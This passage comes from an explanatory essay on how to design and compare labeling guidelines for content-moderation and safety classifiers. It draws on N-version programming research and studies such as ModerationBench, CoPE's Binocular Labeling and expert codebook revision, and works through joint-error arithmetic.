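Majumdar and colleagues' published scores don't show how many posts Gemma missed under both conditions. The number could be anywhere from zero to seven, and it would be about one if the errors were independent. The observed-to-expected ratio could therefore be anywhere from zero, if the two versions never failed on the same post, to more than eight, if the written policy caught nothing the examples had missed. Finding the actual ratio would require comparing the model's answers post by post.

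Even that count would be of little use for measuring policy errors, because the annotators who made the reference labels relied only on Bluesky's official definitions. Both conditions also used those definitions, so the experiment compares two guidelines under one policy.

As the researchers added detail to the written policy, 95–96% of Gemma 4's and Qwen 3.5's decisions on random posts stayed the same. This is weak evidence that instructions hardly matter, because about 97% of those posts were harmless, and a model that never flagged anything would have had 100% of its decisions stay the same.

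ModerationBench also includes a test with two entirely different policies. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 with its own taxonomy and then with Bluesky's policy. On the posts that resembled moderated ones, it caught 47% of the harmful posts with its own taxonomy and 52% with Bluesky's. Llama 4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, caught 93% with Bluesky's policy. Training on one taxonomy seems to have locked in many of the classifier's judgments, so changing only the policy text in such a classifier probably won't change its errors much.

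### When a shorter list raises agreement

Changing a guideline can also raise the agreement score without changing anyone's judgment. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, sorted these notes by topic and had people check the categories. Four annotators each labeled 201 notes, with three annotators per note. The researchers then merged related categories and reported agreement again.

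| | 60 categories | 42 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.338 | 0.431 |
| All three annotators agree | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| Majority matches the language model's label | 36.2% | 45.9% |

Merging categories could alone explain the increase in agreement. One of the new categories, "Health & medicine", combined "Health & medical misinformation" with "Vaccine & drug misinformation". If one annotator put a note about a vaccine in the first category and another put it in the second, they disagreed under the old list but would agree under the new one.

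Kappa's correction for chance doesn't prevent this. Suppose two annotators agree on 50 notes about sport. They also label 50 notes about medicine, each using "health" for half and "vaccines" for half, and they choose the same one 25 times. Their overall agreement is 75%, chance agreement is 37.5%, and kappa is

(0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.60.

After the two medical categories are merged, kappa is 1, although neither annotator has reconsidered a single note.

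Mohammadi and colleagues don't specify whether the annotators relabeled the notes using the shorter list, so it is unclear whether the new categories were also easier to apply. The figures don't measure accuracy either, since the only outside comparison is with labels from a language model. For safety data, merging categories might not change which requests are blocked. If two annotators both disallow a request but put it in different harm categories, combining those categories raises their agreement about the category, but the request is blocked either way.

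### The comparison that is missing

These experiments leave little doubt that definitions, examples and even screen layouts affect labels. But none of the studies described here compares how many errors two teams or models share when they follow the same guideline with how many they share when they follow different ones.

| Study | What changed | Repeated the same instructions for comparison? | Standard for errors |
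|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Definition or none | No | None |
| Kern and colleagues | Screen layout | No | None |
| Parmar and colleagues | Worked examples | No | The datasets' own answers, for the tests on models |
| Melis and colleagues | Parts of a definition | Yes | The datasets' own labels |
| Weng and colleagues | Wording or strictness | Yes | None; counted changed verdicts |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Written rules or examples | No | Labels based on Bluesky's definitions |
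| Mohammadi and colleagues | Number of categories | No | None; compared with a language model's labels |

Researchers who work with language models could fill part of this gap quickly. Weng and colleagues have shown how to separate the effect of a rewrite from ordinary noise, and ModerationBench supplies posts with human labels. Counting joint errors would require only the individual verdicts under each policy. The reference labels would be the expensive part, because someone would have to pay experts to judge several thousand harmful items, plus enough harmless ones to measure false positives, without showing the experts either guideline.

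## Comparing two guidelines, combining them, or perfecting one

Nobody has measured how many joint errors separate guidelines prevent, but some of their costs are easier to estimate. Two guidelines produce more disagreements than one, and someone has to decide what each disagreement means. The developer can then combine the two sets of judgments or use the disagreements to improve the policy. The money for a second guideline might be better spent on perfecting a single one.

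### Errors and differences of definition

Suppose team A's guideline bans plans for fasts longer than three days, while team B's bans plans for fasts meant to cause weight loss.

| Request | Team A | Team B | Block if either flags it | Block only if both flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day fast to lose weight | Disallowed | Disallowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ten-day religious fast | Disallowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
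| One-day fast to lose weight | Allowed | Disallowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| One-day religious fast | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The teams disagree about two of the four requests, although both applied their guidelines correctly. Each way of combining their labels creates a rule that nobody wrote. The first rule is stricter than either guideline, and the second is more lenient.

Voting can make the labels inconsistent as well. If the developer pools equal numbers of labelers from the two teams and sends each item to three of them at random, the ten-day religious fast has an even chance of being labeled "disallowed". Two identical requests could receive opposite labels, and a classifier trained on them would have no consistent rule to learn.

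Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches to labeling. In descriptive labeling, people give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labeling, they set their opinions aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs the first, while a company enforcing a content policy needs the second. Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that neither capture a range of beliefs in a usable form nor apply one belief consistently. Pooling labels from two guidelines would produce such a dataset. Training a separate classifier on each team's labels would avoid the problem because each set would still follow a single definition.

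Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking labelers for their opinions. A developer who gave two teams only brief definitions would therefore mostly be comparing the labelers' opinions. A useful comparison needs two detailed guidelines. These are expensive because their writers have to know both the subject and the data, and labelers need training and time to consult them.

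Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement between labelers who share one detailed guideline as a sign that someone misapplied the guideline or that it was inadequate. When labelers use two different guidelines, they may also disagree because the definitions differ, and it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which explanation is right.

One remedy is to have labelers record the clause they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most labeling projects lose this information, and proposes a method that keeps it with each label. If team A's labeler cites the three-day limit for a ten-day religious fast and team B's cites the lack of a weight-loss aim, the two teams' definitions differ. If team A's labeler cites the three-day limit for a one-day fast, she has misapplied it. If nobody can find a relevant clause, the guidelines may not cover the case.

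These records can also show that two labelers chose the same label for different reasons. Both might allow the novelist's question about painkillers, one because of the fiction exception and the other because she didn't notice that it asked for a dose. Vouk and McAllister report a similar benefit in the NASA experiment, where comparing more of each program's outputs revealed more failures.

### Combining two classifiers

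How to combine two classifiers depends on how serious it is to miss a harmful item compared with wrongly flagging a harmless one. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 items, 500 are harmful by the developer's chosen standard. Each classifier misses 10% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. Both miss the same 3% of harmful items, three times the share expected if their errors were independent, and both wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless items.

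| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one classifier | 50 | 380 |
| Block if either flags the item | 15 | 380 + 380 − 95 = 665 |
| Block only if both flag it | 50 + 50 − 15 = 85 | 95 |

Compared with a single classifier, blocking on either flag catches 35 more harmful items and blocks 285 more harmless ones, or about eight harmless items for each additional harmful one. Requiring both flags catches 35 fewer harmful items and blocks 285 fewer harmless ones. The developer should block on either flag if missing a harmful item is more than about eight times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and require both if it is less.

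A single classifier never comes out ahead on this measure, because its error counts are the average of the other two rows. But the measure leaves out the cost of the second guideline, team and classifier, and a single classifier could be the better choice once the developer includes that cost.

If there is time, human reviewers can settle the disputed items instead. The two classifiers disagree on 640 items, 70 of them harmful. A reviewer who judged all 640 correctly would leave only the 15 shared misses and 95 shared false flags. One who was right 90% of the time would leave 22 misses and 152 false flags. This might work for a dataset or a social network's moderation queue, but a chatbot usually has to answer immediately.

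All these counts depend on the chosen standard. A classifier that flags one-day fasts for weight loss is wrong by team A's definition and right by team B's.

### The case for one well-tested policy

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, thought that a disciplined process could prevent most shared faults even if every team worked from the same specification. In his process, the specification states the requirements completely and unambiguously but leaves the teams free to choose their methods. The teams work in isolation and send their questions to a coordinator. When a question exposes a problem in the specification, the coordinator sends a revision to every team and checks that each has acted on it. The finished programs also compare intermediate results at agreed points to catch an error in one program before it spreads.

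Bishop describes the results as a significant improvement. In the first experiment to use the process, six teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only two of the 93 faults were specification faults shared by more than one program. Illegible text and a team's failure to act on a revision caused them, and the researchers changed the process to prevent both problems. In a later flight-control experiment, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Eleven of the twelve programs that Bishop lists had no known faults of any kind by then.

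The number of questions also fell, from an average of 150 per team in the NASA experiment, enough to overload the coordinator, to 11 in the later one. A programmer who doesn't have to ask what a passage means is less likely to guess wrong, so supporters of the process could reasonably argue that improving one specification does more good than writing a second.

If a developer's few clinicians and policy experts split their time between two labeling guidelines, both may be worse than a single shared one would have been. A correction to a shared policy improves every team's labels, and a good clarification can prevent more of the cases that both teams miss than separate drafts would, even though it makes the teams less independent. A single written standard is also more visible, so outsiders can challenge it more easily. Röttger and colleagues count this visibility among the advantages of prescriptive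 labeling.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that no controlled experiment supported the claims for Avizienis's process. Testing those claims would require developing the same application under different procedures and checking whether the number of correlated failures differed significantly. The six-language experiment had not done this. Its published results counted the faults in the programs but not how often the programs failed together, and programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input.

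Knight and Leveson also thought the six-language experiment had found few identical faults partly because it restricted the programmers. Its specification had 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, while theirs had six pages and deliberately left out algorithms. The Los Angeles researchers themselves concluded that they had overspecified part of the logic, which made the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson considered the designs practically identical, so they were not surprised that comparing the programs with one another had revealed few identical faults.

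They wrote this reply before the later flight-control experiment, but their demand for a controlled comparison applies to that experiment too. The team that asked 11 questions and the team that asked 150 were working on different problems. The later experiment also used much more extensive acceptance tests than earlier experiments had, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the process rather than the tests.

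Labeling guidelines that settle every common case can raise the same suspicion as the 64-page specification, because labelers who follow them will agree whether or not the guidelines are right. Even Bishop, who was impressed by the process, warned that relying too heavily on separate programs could lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification".

### Using disagreement to repair the policy

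A developer can use a second guideline temporarily. Two writers each draft a guideline, two teams label the same items, and the developer uses the disagreements to repair the policy. This improves the single policy that some people prefer, and it uses the separate drafting that others prefer where the results are easiest to interpret. Bishop saw a similar advantage in N-version programming, which subjects the specification to more independent scrutiny.

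Software engineers have used comparison to find faults at two stages. Ramamoorthy and colleagues compared two formal specifications before anyone wrote the programs. In back-to-back testing, engineers run separately written programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference in the outputs. Vouk and McAllister stress that engineers should search all the versions for faults, even if only one disagrees with the rest. The search makes people reread code and reconsider methods they had assumed were correct.

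Researchers reran the Project on Diverse Software and found 31 of the 33 faults by back-to-back testing. When they then compared the new programs with the original project's supposedly perfect ones, they found a fault that the original programs shared. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it.

Back-to-back testing found only 18 of 27 faults in a study of launch interceptor programs, and 123 of 270 in another experiment. Bishop suspects a difference in procedure explains part of the gap. Both studies counted a fault as found only if a majority of programs outvoted the faulty one, so they counted none when a correct program was outvoted.

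According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, comparing the NASA experiment's programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of the faults. Comparing five at a time could have detected four of the seven shared faults.

#### Binocular Labeling

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues developed a similar procedure for content policies while building CoPE, a small classifier that takes any written policy as input. To train it, they needed policies clear enough to give every item a single correct label. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call their procedure Binocular Labeling:

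1. The team writes a policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words, keeping the meaning, format and length the same. People tidy up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labels a set of posts under the rewritten policy and then labels them again under the original.
4. The team sets aside every post that received the same label twice.
5. For each of the others, people decide which label is more faithful to the original policy.
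6. They revise the policy to clear up the ambiguities they have found, using the tool's explanations of its labels as a guide.
7. They repeat the process with a new paraphrase until the two sets of labels match with an F1 score above 0.9.

Two versions of a policy can have an F1 score of 0.9 and still disagree on some posts. If each version flags 100 of 1,000 posts and 90 of those are the same, the score is 0.9 and the versions disagree on 20 posts. People correct the remaining discrepancies after the last round.

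The procedure works for ambiguous words such as "dose". Suppose the rewritten policy refers to "an amount to take", and the tool flags a question about the maximum dose on a painkiller's packet under one wording but not the other. The reviewers notice the mismatch, decide whether the clause should cover that question, and add a sentence saying so. They would not notice the mistaken ruling about novels, because the paraphrase would repeat it, the labels would match, and the team would set the novelist's request aside in step 4.

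Chakrabarti and colleagues were not trying to catch such mistakes. They write that whether a policy's answers are wise is "immaterial" to their training method. They produced stricter and more lenient versions of each policy so that the classifier would have to follow the policy's text instead of learning one general idea of harm.

The stopping rule is also narrower than their definition of a clear policy, which independent readers apply the same way without conferring. Step 7 measures whether one AI tool gives the same answers when the wording changes. If GPT-4 makes the same mistakes with both versions, nobody will review the affected posts.

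A policy revised to work with one model may not work as well with another. Zentropi, the company behind CoPE and its successor, warns in the successor's documentation, *CoPE-B-A4B*, that policies optimized for the first model may need rephrasing for the second. In Zentropi's tests, the average F1 score rose slightly, from 0.80 with the first model to 0.81 with the second, but the score for sexual content fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Zentropi suggests fixing this by writing a policy that matches the customer's own "golden" set of labels, which are treated as correct. The policy would then be written to reproduce any mistakes in those labels.

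| Method | What differs | What people compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamoorthy and colleagues' dual specifications | Two formal specifications | The specifications | The requirement both describe |
| Back-to-back testing | The programs | Their outputs | Usually the specification |
| Binocular Labeling | The policy's wording | Labels from one AI tool | The policy's rules and the tool |
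| Two drafted guidelines | Rulings, examples and labelers | The teams' labels | The policy and the idea of harm |

To find mistakes as well as ambiguous wording, a developer could replace the paraphrase with a second guideline, written from the policy's stated purpose by someone who hasn't seen the first. If only one of the two guidelines counted every mention of a novel as help with fiction, the teams would disagree on the novelist's request. The reviewers should then ask which label serves the clause's purpose, because asking which is more faithful to the first guideline, as in step 5, would restore any mistake in that guideline.

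#### Who should settle the disagreements

AI models can point out where a policy needs work, but one experiment suggests that people who know the policy's purpose should decide how to revise it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a codebook, or labeling guideline, for classifying what mathematics tutors say to students. Six language models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 remarks. The researchers then tried several ways of using the models' disagreements to revise the codebook, and measured how well the same models labeled 4,032 other remarks with each revision.

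| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | |
| AI revises it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts check and edit the AI's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions about the disagreements, and AI revises (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons, and AI revises | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including other project work |

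The models' disagreements were useless until someone resolved them. Checking the AI's edits was also a poor use of the experts' time, perhaps because a plausible sentence about a borderline case is easy to approve. Judging 120 actual cases and explaining the decisions worked much better.

The comparison with the six-month codebook is less fair than it looks, because the two experts brought the experience of those six months to the three hours they spent on the disputed cases. The same two experts also produced the reference labels, so the experiment measures how well a codebook conveyed their judgment, not whether that judgment was right.

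Using models to find ambiguous passages seems reasonable because models tend to disagree about the same texts that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human labelers. In the studies with more reliable labels, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time on texts where two other people agreed, and 66% of the time where those two disagreed. But if people tend to make the same mistake about a text, models may well make it too.

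Settling a disputed item doesn't necessarily fix the guideline. Two annotators disagreed on 31 of the random posts in ModerationBench, a collection of Bluesky posts. Majumdar and colleagues report that discussion resolved 21 of these disagreements and led to clearer guidelines, while a third annotator decided the other ten. The annotators then applied the refined guidelines to harder posts and disagreed on 283 more, all of which a third annotator decided. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, so the definitions of those labels would have been obvious candidates for another revision.

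### Items on which both guidelines agree

Comparing labels can't expose an error that both teams make. Vouk and McAllister give a formula for the number of random test cases needed to detect a fault, which also works for labels. If a fault in a guideline makes two teams disagree on a proportion *d* of items, the number they must label for a 95% chance of at least one such disagreement is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*).

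Finding a disagreement that occurs on one item in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items, and finding one that occurs on one item in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If both guidelines omit emotional reliance on a chatbot and both teams mark such conversations "allowed", the disagreement rate *d* is zero, and comparing more items will not reveal the omission.

Agreement among the six models in the tutoring experiment was an imperfect sign of accuracy. He et al. ranked the codebook's categories by how much the models disagreed when using them. With the early codebook, the ten categories with the least disagreement had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for the ten with the most. The best revision raised the 0.66 only to 0.73, so many errors remained in categories where the models tended to agree.

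To find shared errors, someone has to examine items the teams agree on, without relying on either guideline. In the example with 10,000 items, both classifiers flag 510, and 95 of these are harmless. A reviewer would find several of those mistakes in a small sample. The shared misses are much harder to find, because only 15 of the 8,850 items that both classifiers allow are harmful. A reviewer would have to check about 1,600 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing items from user complaints or asking clinicians to search for particular dangers would probably be more efficient.

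### What happens when the guidelines merge

After comparing two guidelines, a developer will want to combine the best parts and give both teams the result. Both teams would then follow the same guideline again. Whether this reduces joint misses depends on how well the developer settles the disagreements between the two originals.

Take the fiction clause again, with the same even chance of a wrong draft and the same miss rates of 90% under a wrong draft and 10% under a right one. If two drafts differ, the comparison exposes the clause, and an expert chooses between them. If both are wrong, nobody notices, and the mistake goes into the merged guideline. An expert who chooses correctly 80% of the time therefore leaves the merged clause wrong with probability

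0.25 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.35.

| Arrangement | Each team misses | Both teams miss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draft, never compared | 50% | 41% |
| Two separate drafts, kept apart | 50% | 25% |
| Merged after comparison, expert right 80% of the time | 38% | 29% |
| Merged after comparison, expert always right | 30% | 21% |

Merging makes each team more accurate in both cases. But with the less reliable expert, both teams miss the same request more often than if each had kept its own draft. In this example, merging reduces these joint misses only if the expert is right more than 90% of the time.

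The developer could instead train the main classifier on labels made under the repaired policy, while a second team that never receives that policy keeps labeling a sample of new items under its own guideline. The second team's labels would be less useful for training, but they could still expose a mistake that the merged guideline introduced.
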